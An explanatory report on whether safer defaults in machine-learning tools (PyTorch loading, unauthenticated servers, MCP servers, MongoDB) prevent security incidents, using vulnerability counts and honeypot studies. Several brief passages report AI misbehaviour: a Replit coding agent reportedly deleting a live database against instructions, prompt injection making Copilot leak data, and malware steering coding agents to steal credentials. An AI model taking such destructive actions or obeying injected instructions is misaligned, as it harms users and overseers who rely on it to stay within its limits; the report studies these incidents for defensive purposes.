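# Secure-by-default tools for machine learning: do safer defaults prevent security incidents?

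## What does it mean for software to be secure by default?

A default is what a program does when the user changes no settings. Software is secure by default when this behaviour is safe and users have to opt in to anything dangerous. The idea is decades older than modern machine learning and applies equally to routers, databases and neural networks.

PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training neural networks, provides an example in `torch.load`, the function that reads a saved model from disk. Suppose a developer downloads a model from a stranger and runs `torch.load("model.pt")`. Before version 2.6, that line loaded the file with pickle, Python's built-in module for saving and loading objects. A pickle file can import and run functions as it loads, so whoever made the file could run any commands they chose on the developer's machine (arbitrary code execution). Since version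 2.6, the same line loads only tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a trained model) and a few plain data types, and it raises an error for anything else.

The difference is the default value of one argument, `weights_only`, which the developers changed from False to True. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change and called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe", but said only that the new one would "incrementally improve" safety. PyTorch's *torch.load* reference page still carries a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

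### The parts of a machine-learning system

A deployed AI system is a stack of separate products, mostly from different makers, and a model passes through nearly all of them. Engineers define and train the model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. They save its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, in a model file or checkpoint, and may upload that file to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where others can download it. A company that wants to use the model loads the file into an inference server, a program such as vLLM or Ollama that keeps the model in memory and answers requests. If the company wants the model to act as well as answer, it adds an agent framework such as LangChain, which turns the model's output into actions such as reading files, calling other services and running commands. The model runs on a GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic, which the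 operating system controls through privileged software called a driver.

Each of these products comes with decisions already made for the user. A loader may or may not run code from a file. A server may accept requests only from its own machine (localhost) or from anyone who can reach it over the network. An agent framework may require a person's approval before it runs a command, or run it without approval. A GPU may or may not encrypt the data in its memory.

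### From weakness to incident

This report distinguishes four terms that are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Exposure means that an attacker can reach the flaw in a particular installation. An exploit is the code or technique that makes use of the flaw, and an incident is an actual compromise or harm.

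The old `torch.load` had a vulnerability: it could run code contained in the files it loaded. A laboratory that loads files from strangers is exposed, while one that loads only its own files on a closed network is hardly exposed at all. A model file with a hidden command inside is an exploit. An incident occurs when someone loads the file and the command runs. At least one such incident has occurred: mikaylagawarecki cites an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked large training runs by planting exploits of this kind in checkpoints.

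The CVE Program catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities and gives each one an identifier, so that everybody can be sure they mean the same flaw. People loosely call an entry in the catalogue a CVE. Many entries have a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and scores of 9.0 or above critical. The basic score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not whether anyone has tried it.

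The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three requirements for a listing: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Scanning for the flaw or demonstrating it in research does not count as use, but a failed attack does, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that attackers want to use a flaw, but weaker evidence that anyone has been harmed. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026. One recent addition was a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models.

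Neither catalogue is well suited to recording unsafe defaults. If a program behaves as its manual describes, its makers may deny that it has a flaw. There may then be no CVE, update or KEV entry, even if the default has made many break-ins possible.

The great majority of published vulnerabilities have led to no known attack. By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent or so. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a much lower figure from Google's threat analysts, who found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, while monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. The two firms evidently count exploitation differently.

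The number of CVEs can rise without software getting worse. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding bugs. Most of those bugs had presumably been there for some time, and people had started looking harder. A project that adopts a safer default in such a year may well have more CVEs afterwards, so the raw count is poor evidence of whether safer defaults work.

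CISA has moved away from using severity to decide what to fix first. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive under which US federal agencies no longer have to rank fixes by CVSS score. Instead, they consider whether the public can reach the system, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker could automate every step, and how much control a successful attack would give.

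### An old principle and its neighbours

The reasoning behind secure defaults was in print by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They noted that many of the most widely used commercial systems of the day had no protection against a determined user. One principle, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. In present-day terms, the system should use an allowlist, which lists what is permitted and refuses everything else, rather than a denylist, which does the reverse.

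They argue that the designers of a large system will overlook some things and get some rules wrong. If the system works by granting permission, a mistake usually shuts out someone who should have access, and it soon comes to light. If it works by listing what to forbid, a mistake lets in someone who should have been kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The two versions of `torch.load` differ in the same way. The new default raises an error when a harmless file contains an unusual object, so the user finds out at once. Under the old default, a malicious file could load and the model could still work, giving the user no reason to look further.

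Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for "psychological acceptability", meaning protection so easy to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. A loader that rejected half of all harmless files would be fail-safe but would not meet this requirement, because its users would soon learn to switch the protection off. They wrote that their eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules.

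In April 2023, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), written with the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners, turned what had been advice to designers into a public demand on manufacturers. Agencies from twelve other countries joined in the expanded edition that October, which explicitly covers makers of AI software and models. In that edition, CISA and its partners call a product secure by default if it withstands the most common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge and with no extra steps. They add that customers who switch away from the safe setting should be acutely aware that they are raising their risk.

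Secure by design is a wider term that covers everything a manufacturer does, from planning onward, to keep attackers out. The agencies treat secure defaults as one form of it. The distinction matters most when design removes a hazard entirely. For example, moving to a memory-safe programming language such as Rust can eliminate a whole class of memory errors, leaving the user nothing to configure. A secure default often leaves the hazard in the product, and a user can expose it by changing a setting.

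A hardening guide takes the opposite approach to a secure default, listing the settings that customers should change after installation to make a product safe. CISA and its partners object that many organisations never learn that such guides exist, and that attackers can use them to find weak points. They want manufacturers to ship products locked down and instead publish "loosening guides" that explain the risks of relaxing each setting. The PyTorch announcement is close to a loosening guide, since it lists the cases in which users will need to relax the new setting.

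Patching repairs a particular flaw once the product is in use, and it too depends on the customer, who has to install the update. Many customers do so late or not at all. Tenable, a security vendor, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report as showing that the share of vulnerabilities organisations fully remediated fell from 38 percent the year before. A patch also rarely removes an intruder who is already inside, as Mascellino points out, which is why the June directive has agencies look for signs of intrusion when they fix the most serious flaws. A changed default usually reaches existing users as an update too, with the same delay, but anyone who installs the software afterwards gets the safer setting without doing anything.

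The two CISA officials who led the American Secure by Design campaign resigned in April 2025, by which time some 300 firms had signed the agency's voluntary pledge, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). The agency's acting director told Cybersecurity Dive that it remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". Firms face separate pressure from legal duties, such as those in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

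### Grades of default

Defaults vary in strength, and one product can move from grade to grade over the years.

The weakest measure is a warning, which doesn't stop the program from running. PyTorch's older documentation warned users that `torch.load` relied on an insecure module and that they should load only data they trusted. Automatic code checkers can also give this kind of warning. For example, Bandit's *B614* check flags unsafe uses of `torch.load` in a developer's own code.

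An opt-in protection does nothing until the user turns it on. `weights_only` began as opt-in. PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load* introduced the restricted loader but left it off by default. An opt-out protection is on until the user turns it off, as `weights_only` has been in `torch.load` since version 2.6.

An even stricter default requires users to set an explicit flag with an off-putting name before they can do something dangerous. In LangChain, users must set `allow_dangerous_deserialization=True` to load certain stored indexes that rely on pickle. Deserialization means rebuilding objects in memory from a saved file. In the strictest approach, the maker removes the danger altogether. The safetensors file format, as Snyk Labs explains, holds only raw tensor data, so the file has no place for code that a loader might run.

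The biggest step on this scale is from opt-in to opt-out, because that is where the person who does nothing goes from unprotected to protected. CISA and its partners ask for this step for administrators' multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), having found many administrators without it. An ugly flag makes it harder to give up the protection without thinking, but adds nothing for the person who does nothing. `weights_only=False` looks like a technical preference, and a tired engineer may paste it in from a forum answer to make an error go away. A flag containing the word "dangerous" is harder to paste without noticing, though it can hardly stop anyone. Removing the unsafe option protects even careless users but is less convenient. A safetensors file cannot carry the code of a custom network layer, so users have to obtain the network's structure separately.

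### What has to hold before a safer default prevents incidents

A safer default can reduce successful attacks only if users run the new version and nothing overrides the default. A machine with PyTorch 2.5 keeps the old behaviour even though later versions have changed it. An override deliberately restores the unsafe behaviour, and it may come from the user or from a library that the user's program relies on. The announcement of the new `torch.load` told people to set `weights_only=False` if they needed to load whole saved modules instead of just weights.

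The protection also has to resist bypass, meaning an attack that succeeds even when the safe setting is on. In April 2025, GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025) advisory described a way to run commands through `torch.load` even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) records another flaw in the same restricted loader, with a severity score of 8.8.

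Finally, attackers must not simply switch to another route, a response that criminologists and security researchers call displacement. Someone who can no longer hide commands in a model file may try a tampered software package or a server that anyone can reach. The ByteDance intern is an example, because mikaylagawarecki mentions other methods besides planted checkpoints. A safer loader might have blocked the checkpoints but left a determined insider with the other methods.

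All four conditions are matters of degree. If half of all users upgrade and half of those keep the safe setting, the default protects at most a quarter of users, and fewer if attackers can bypass it. Download statistics can roughly indicate how many people have upgraded, and searches of public code can show how many override the setting. Displacement is much harder to observe because doing so requires records of incidents by every route, including those the new default doesn't affect.

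## Which weaknesses in machine-learning software can a default prevent?

A default can prevent an attack only if the dangerous behaviour is optional. A loader can read the numbers in a file without running code from it, so developers can disable code execution with little inconvenience to most users. No setting removes a memory bug, although one may keep attackers away from the buggy code. Language models also have weaknesses that come from functions they need, such as reading text written by strangers, and a default can't switch these off without making the product useless.

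### Weaknesses that a default can largely prevent

Unsafe deserialization, which let model files run code through the old `torch.load`, is the clearest case of a weakness that a default can prevent. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues from the security company Trend Micro, cites flaws of this type in HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, two generative models from Tencent. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A loader that accepts only plain data by default stops model files from running code this way for everyone who keeps the setting.

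Some models come with their own Python code, which they need because their structure doesn't fit the standard parts that libraries provide. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines such code on five model-sharing platforms. If a library runs the code without asking, a user who loads a model also runs a stranger's code. A safer default blocks the code until the user agrees, but anyone who wants that model will have to agree. Coding agents have a similar problem with the projects they open. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists a flaw, catalogued in 2025, that let a malicious configuration file in a project run as soon as a popular coding agent opened the project.

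A service without a password is an even simpler weakness, because anyone who can reach the server can use it. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, shipped an older server with authentication switched off. According to the maintainers' advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), any caller could list the agents and start their workflow. GitHub published the advisory on 11 May 2026, and the security company Sysdig saw a scanner probing for the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes later. The scanner checked whether servers were vulnerable but did not start any workflows.

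A password doesn't protect a product if every copy has the same one. MLflow, which teams use to track training runs, has default login details in a file called `basic_auth.ini`. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-2635*, attackers can use them to get in and run code as the administrator. MLflow could instead generate a random password during installation, or refuse to start until the administrator sets one.

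Agents often have more permissions than their tasks require. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), by staff of the vendor Bluebear Security, cites an August 2025 advisory on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose default allowlist was so permissive that the agent could read files without authorisation and send data out over the network. Excessive permissions can also do damage without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. If the agent had lacked write access to live data by default, it couldn't have deleted the database, even if it ignored its instructions.

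### Weaknesses that a default can only contain

Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. It happens when the program adds a file name from a request to a folder path without checking it, so a name containing `../` can lead anywhere on the disk. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 2024 in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models. The fix is a check in the code, but a default can limit the damage, for instance by running the program under an account that can read only the program's files.

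In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, often that of an internal service outsiders can't reach. Ma and colleagues give the example of a 2024 flaw in LiteLLM. Blocking internal addresses by default stops many of these attacks, but some installations need to reach such addresses, and their operators will switch the block off.

A related flaw from 2025 let attackers work through the victim's browser. It affected a toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious website redirects its own domain name to the visitor's machine, and the browser then lets the site send requests to an MCP server running there. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66414*, the toolkit had a protection against this, but it was off by default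 before version 1.24.0. The attack worked only on local servers without authentication, whose owners may have assumed that binding them to localhost was enough protection.

Memory errors occur when low-level code reads or writes outside its own memory, and a crafted file can trigger one in the parser that reads it. A product can ship with rarely used file formats switched off, which leaves attackers less code to attack, but it can't switch off the parser for the format everyone uses. Safe loading modes also offer incomplete protection because they can contain bugs of their own, as PyTorch's restricted loader did.

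### Weaknesses beyond the reach of a default

Prompt injection hides instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Models cannot reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's, so vendors have no safe default to ship. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to customers.

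Defaults can still limit what a model does after a successful prompt injection. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, labelled 100 GitHub security advisories by hand. Eighteen involved prompt injection, and ten of those also involved "excessive agency", meaning the model had too much freedom or too many permissions. Tighter defaults might have made those ten less dangerous.

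Poisoned training data corrupts a model's behaviour before anyone installs it. Adversarial inputs are images, sounds or texts that an attacker has altered, sometimes imperceptibly, so that the model produces the wrong output. In both cases the software may be working as its developers intended, and the problem is in what the model has learned. Vulnerability records are a poor guide to either problem. Shifat and colleagues labelled seven advisories as poisoning, mostly in components that look up documents for a model, but four of the seven were also deserialization flaws.

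A package's own defaults can't prevent a hijacked release, because an attacker who takes over the maker's publishing account or build system writes the whole release, including its defaults. To the victim, this can look much like an unsafe default, which the maker chose and can reverse. In both cases, the victim installs a well-known product in the ordinary way and ends up exposed. In 2026, attackers placed backdoored versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and people downloaded them about 47,000 times in three hours, according to a second-hand figure in *aiAuthZ*. An unsafe default usually lasts much longer, and every new installation inherits it.

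Defaults in other products could still help. An installer that waited a few days before accepting new releases would have skipped the bad LiteLLM versions. Software that connects to MCP servers could warn users when a server's address changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry and found that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol did not notify users who had already installed them. A move can be harmless, but a hijacker would also move the server to a different host.

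In August 2025, attackers hijacked Nx, a system for building software, and used it to spread malware. According to Girnus and colleagues, the malware looked for coding agents on the victim's machine and prompted them to search the files and steal credentials. Tighter permissions for the agents could have made them less useful to the malware, but would not have kept it out.

### What the published counts measure

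The largest count comes from Girnus and colleagues, who searched 330,239 CVEs for keywords, used a language model to check the matches, and found 6,086 that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 51.4 percent involved GPU software and hardware, 26.7 percent machine-learning frameworks, and 20.4 percent tools and applications for language models. A CVE can belong to more than one group.

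The share of flaws that defaults can prevent depends heavily on what counts as AI software. The GPU group includes Nvidia's drivers, which also run on machines that do no machine learning. Most of the flaws in this group are memory errors, which defaults can do little about. The authors give no error rate for their classification, and their totals partly reflect where people looked for flaws. For example, they attribute a jump in 2021 to Google's audits of TensorFlow.

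Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* covers a narrower and more recent set, all 1,352 GitHub-reviewed advisories for PyPI packages from January to June 2026. Advisories for AI tools made up 16 percent of the total in January and 34 percent in June. PraisonAI accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, including 38 published on one day, which Costa takes as a sign of a systematic audit. Without PraisonAI, the monthly number of AI advisories still rose from 16 to 47. So the increase is broad, though closer scrutiny may again explain much of it.

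Both counts come from companies that sell security products, and neither measures attacks. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database, and the article argues that public databases miss too much.

Academic studies indicate that most published flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds, which matters for defaults. Shifat and colleagues examined 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 and found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models. Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 open-source AI components, and only 41 of them required a language model as part of the attack. Prompt injection and related attacks therefore make up little of the published record, perhaps partly because the record is designed for flaws in code.

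### Why most counts cannot tell a bad default from a bug

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of flaw, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Vulnerability databases use its labels to record the type of flaw behind a CVE. The label for unsafe defaults, MITRE's *CWE-1188*, applies when a product starts with an insecure default that the installer, administrator or maintainer is meant to change. According to MITRE, developers often leave a product as open and easy to use as possible because they assume the administrator can or should secure it later.

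The number of CVEs labeled CWE-1188 almost certainly greatly understates how common unsafe defaults are, because many of them have other labels. Exploit Intel's *CWE-1188*, a page from a third-party database, lists only 288 CVEs across all kinds of software, fewer than one for every thousand in Trend Micro's collection.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) gives PraisonAI's missing password three labels: missing authentication, exposure of a resource to the wrong people, and insecure default (CWE-1188). A count that assigns each vulnerability to one main weakness could put it under any of the three. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* lists MLflow's shared password under a separate label for default passwords, CWE-1393, so a search for CWE-1188 misses it.

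Attackers can run code on Ray, a framework for spreading computation over many machines, through its job-submission interface, yet NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) classifies this as server-side request forgery. A separate CVE named Ray's disabled authentication, but NVD lists it as rejected because it was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

The opposite confusion arises when a safe default limits who is exposed to a bug. Costa mentions an authentication bypass in MLflow that lets strangers run code, but only if the operator has enabled job execution, which is off by default, and put a privileged function on the allowlist. Counting authentication flaws puts this one in the same category as PraisonAI's server, although MLflow's default protected most users.

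Many records have no usable label. Only 664 of Trend Micro's 6,086 AI-related CVEs have a CWE classification, and 69 of Costa's 347 AI advisories have no CVE identifier.

### How much of the problem could defaults reach?

The best available approach is to add up the types of flaw that defaults can affect. The table shows how common four of these types are in three collections. A dash means the authors gave no overall figure for that type.

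| Weakness | Girnus and colleagues, 664 CVEs | Shifat and colleagues, 295 advisories | Costa, 347 advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 5.7% | 7.5% | – |
| Missing authentication | – | – | 8% |
| Path traversal | 3.0% | 6.1% | 12% |
| Server-side request forgery | 3.9% | – | 9% |

Deserialization and missing authentication, which defaults can largely prevent, together account for about 15 percent. Some of those flaws are bugs that a default would not prevent, such as one forgotten login check in a server that otherwise requires a password, so a cautious estimate of the preventable share is about a tenth. Defaults can only limit the damage from path traversal and request forgery. Including these brings the total to just over a third, using the highest figure in each row.

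So defaults could plausibly address between a tenth and a third of the published flaws in AI frameworks and tools. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the collections differ and one flaw can have several labels. It excludes excessive permissions, which have no separate CWE figure here. Including GPU flaws, which make up half of Trend Micro's tally, would roughly halve both ends of the range.

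Developers' complaints suggest a similar scale. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025) analysed 753 security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub. Deployment problems appeared in 21.65 percent of the posts, and the most common kind of deployment problem was insecure defaults and users' misconfigurations. Their broad definition of security included crashes caused by incompatible files.

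The share of weaknesses that a default might prevent can be much higher for particular products. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 MCP servers and flagged 9.57 percent for accepting network requests without authentication. Manual checks confirmed 30 of 42 such findings, which suggests a true figure near 7 percent. The corrected figure for serious weaknesses of any kind was about 7.6 percent, so a default might prevent most of the serious problems that the scanner could detect.

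The available data are not enough to estimate what share of actual incidents unsafe defaults cause. Kumar and colleagues have 487 records of agent failures and attacks, but they warn that public disclosures are a selected sample that cannot show failure rates or whether a control works. The share of flaws is a poor substitute because an unsafe default counts as one flaw at most, even if thousands of installations inherit it. Unsafe defaults could therefore be responsible for a larger share of break-ins than of CVEs.

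## Have safer defaults reduced attacks in ordinary software?

Safer defaults have sharply reduced the number of unprotected systems in several kinds of ordinary software. There is much less evidence that they have reduced the number of people attacked, because hardly anyone has counted victims and attackers have sometimes changed their methods within months. The evidence is still better than for AI, because defaults in databases, office programs and web tools changed years ago and researchers have had time to measure the results.

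### Do people keep the default?

Psychologists and economists have studied how often people keep a default, mostly in decisions outside computing, such as whether to register as an organ donor or join a pension plan. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared a group that had to opt in to something with a group that had to opt out of it. The opt-out groups chose it more often, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, and by about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no.

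The results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better when people took the preset option as a recommendation or as the normal state of affairs.

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can make the effect look larger than it is. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, but they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. In 2022 a wider dispute followed over "nudges", a term for many kinds of intervention, including defaults, reminders and relabelled menus. Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting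 for publication bias*, corrected the same data for unpublished studies and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they got 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence inconclusive.

Two replies give reasons to discount the near-zero average. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argue that an average of such different interventions is meaningless. They add that researchers may not bother to study defaults whose effects everyone already knows, which would bias the literature toward understating effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the observed effects are positive. The corrections produce an average near zero because they are based on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies many unpublished negative results. Those results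 may exist, but the data cannot show whether they do.

The dispute is mainly about nudges in general, and the evidence for defaults seems reasonably solid. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, though this is based on 14 observations and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00.

Defaults can strongly affect what people choose but have little effect on outcomes. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues followed nine American workplace pension plans that used automatic policies, such as enrolling employees unless they objected. Earlier research had found large jumps in participation, but in the long run saving rose by only 0.6 percent of income, because employees changed jobs, withdrew their balances when they left, and opted out of automatic contribution increases. In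 security, too, users can keep a default setting without benefiting from it.

### What programmers do with safe and unsafe tools

Programmers choose settings on behalf of everyone who uses their software, and two experiments have tested how much programming tools influence those choices. For *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues recruited 256 Python developers through GitHub and gave each of them short encryption tasks using one of five libraries. Three were advertised as easy to use and left programmers few decisions to make. The other two were older and offered many more options, such as key length and encryption method.

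The simpler libraries led to somewhat more secure code because they gave programmers fewer chances to make mistakes, such as choosing a bad key length. But some offered no easy way to store a key safely, so participants improvised. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer mistakenly believed the code was secure. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues note in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) that for most of the libraries, fewer than 80 percent of solutions were secure.

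The experiment does not isolate the effect of defaults, because the libraries also differed in their documentation and features. Dropout rates varied widely between libraries, and the researchers had to assign more people to the groups with high dropout. If the weaker programmers gave up on the harder libraries, the results would make those libraries look safer than they are.

Naiakshina and colleagues studied what happens when a safe option is available but off by default. They paid 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn 100 euros each to spend up to eight hours building the registration page of a social network. Half used Spring, a framework that includes a tool for storing passwords securely, but the programmer has to switch it on. The other half used a framework in which they had to write the protection themselves. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords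 securely and the rest that the study was about how easy the frameworks were to use.

Only 2 of the 20 students without the security instruction tried to store passwords securely, compared with 14 of the 20 who received it. About half of the uninstructed students had Spring's tool available, so most of those who had it must have ignored it. This shows that opt-in protection can go unused, but the experiment did not test a framework that protects passwords automatically. Students may also be more careless than professionals with real users.

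An older study by Finifter and Wagner compared nine versions of the same web application, written by different teams in three programming languages. According to Acar and colleagues, it found that protections the framework applied automatically improved security, while programmers readily forgot or neglected manual ones. Nine programs are a small sample, but the result agrees with the Bonn experiment.

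### Servers that ask for no password

In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022) come closest to directly testing whether safer defaults reduce attacks. They examined 25 popular open-source products with web-based admin pages or interfaces, and found that an outsider could take control of 18 of them without a password. Nine of these were open by default, four had been open in older versions, and five became open if the owner made an easy mistake. Four of the 18 were notebook servers, which let people write and run code in a browser and are standard tools in machine learning.

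On 3 June 2021 the researchers scanned nearly all IPv4 addresses, about 3.5 billion. They found 2.5 million servers running one of the products, of which 4,221 were open to anyone. They also put all 18 products online as honeypots for four weeks and recorded every attack in which someone ran a command. The table gives results for eleven of the products.

| Product | Default | Servers found | Open to anyone | Attacks on the honeypot |
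|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | unsafe | 893 | 73.6% | 132 |
| Hadoop | unsafe | 923 | 60.2% | 1,921 |
| Nomad | unsafe | 1,231 | 59.2% | 0 |
| Zeppelin (notebook) | unsafe | 1,033 | 7.9% | 0 |
| GoCD | unsafe | 587 | 6.1% | 0 |
| Jupyter Notebook | safe since 2016 | 9,549 | 3.3% | 99 |
| Jenkins | safe since 2016 | 2,440 | 3.3% | 4 |
| JupyterLab (notebook) | safe | 1,369 | 3.9% | 29 |
| Consul | safe | 9,447 | 2.0% | 0 |
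| phpMyAdmin | safe | 184,968 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Kubernetes | safe | 706,235 | 0.1% | 0 |

No product with a safe default was open on more than 4 percent of its servers, while every product in the table with an unsafe default, except content management systems such as WordPress, was open on more than 6 percent. Those systems were rarely found open because they are open only until the owner finishes the installation.

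The gap is too large to dismiss, but safer defaults may not explain all of it. People who run Kubernetes, which manages large clusters of machines, may be more skilled than people who try out a notebook. The researchers also looked for Docker on the port it normally uses for unencrypted connections, while installations that require a certificate usually listen on another port. The scan therefore probably missed many protected Docker servers, which would make the true share of open ones lower than 73.6 percent.

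A product that is popular enough will still have many open servers even if it is safe by default. Kubernetes had 495, nearly as many as Hadoop's 556, although the share of its servers that were open was hundreds of times smaller. Products that were safe by default accounted for about a quarter of the open servers in the scan.

Jupyter Notebook began generating a random password during installation with version 4.3, released in December 2016. Karl and colleagues report that very old versions made up less than 5 percent of Jupyter Notebook servers in 2021 but 80 percent of the open ones. By their account, more than half of the old servers were open, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the newer ones. Hadoop never changed its default, and its open servers were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

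Elsewhere in the study, however, the researchers say that most of the open notebooks ran versions released slightly after the change. Both statements can be true only if the "very old" versions include some that already had the safe default. In that case, the 80 percent figure exaggerates what the default achieved. Many owners had evidently removed the password. The researchers found a question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, viewed more than 80,000 times, from someone locked out of their notebook. The accepted answer explained how to switch the password off, with a warning that this was "very unsafe".

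The honeypots recorded 2,195 attacks, which succeeded against seven of the 18 products. The first attack on Hadoop came within an hour, and the first on Jupyter Notebook after two days. On the compromised machines that the researchers examined, attackers had mostly installed cryptocurrency miners. Five attackers carried out about two thirds of the attacks.

These counts cannot show whether safe defaults deter attackers, because the researchers removed the protection from products that normally have it. They do show that attackers were still looking for open Jupyter servers more than four years after the default changed. Most owners were also slow to act, with more than half of the 4,221 servers still open four weeks after the scan. Owners had taken 43 percent offline or put them behind a firewall, and only 3 percent were online and fixed. Some of that 3 percent may have been new WordPress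 sites that counted as fixed only because an attacker had completed the installation before the owner did.

The scan and the honeypots provide good indirect evidence that safe defaults protect servers. Safe defaults were associated with far fewer open servers, and attackers found some kinds of open server within hours or days, so the machines that stayed closed very likely escaped some attacks. The evidence doesn't show whether the attackers then gave up or found other victims. Several of them already attacked more than one product, usually Hadoop together with Docker, or the two Jupyter programs.

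### MongoDB and the limits of a partial default

Older versions of the MongoDB database accepted connections from any address and required no password. A user complained about this in February 2012, and the developers took more than two years to change it, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!* by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In 2015, Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases that anyone could read, holding 595 terabytes of data. Two fifths ran version 1.8.1, which was already years out of date, and most were in commercial clouds, where customers may have been starting new servers from old disk images.

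The number of open MongoDB databases had risen by December 2015, even though newer versions listened only on localhost by default. Dissent (2015), in *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing*, quotes Shodan's founder, John Matherly, who noticed that many of the open databases ran version 3.0, which had the new default. He suggested that people were changing the setting without adding a firewall, or upgrading the program while keeping their old configuration files.

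The new default was also weaker than it looked. In those years it applied to MongoDB's official Linux packages, and someone who installed the program another way could still get the old behaviour. The program itself began to listen only on localhost in version 3.6, at the end of 2017. Authentication stayed off by default throughout. Many ordinary users needed to override the localhost setting. For example, a company that keeps its database and its website on separate machines has to let the database accept outside connections. Once it had done so, MongoDB's defaults gave it no other protection against attackers.

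In January 2017, criminals began wiping or encrypting open databases and leaving ransom notes in them. Rapid7, a security company, scanned the internet and found about 56,000 MongoDB servers. Attackers had already held half of them to ransom, along with 58 percent of about 18,000 servers running Elasticsearch, a search database, and 10 percent of about 4,500 running CouchDB. Some of these databases held only test data. Others had several ransom notes from rival gangs, and some victims who paid could not have recovered their data because the attackers had kept no copy.

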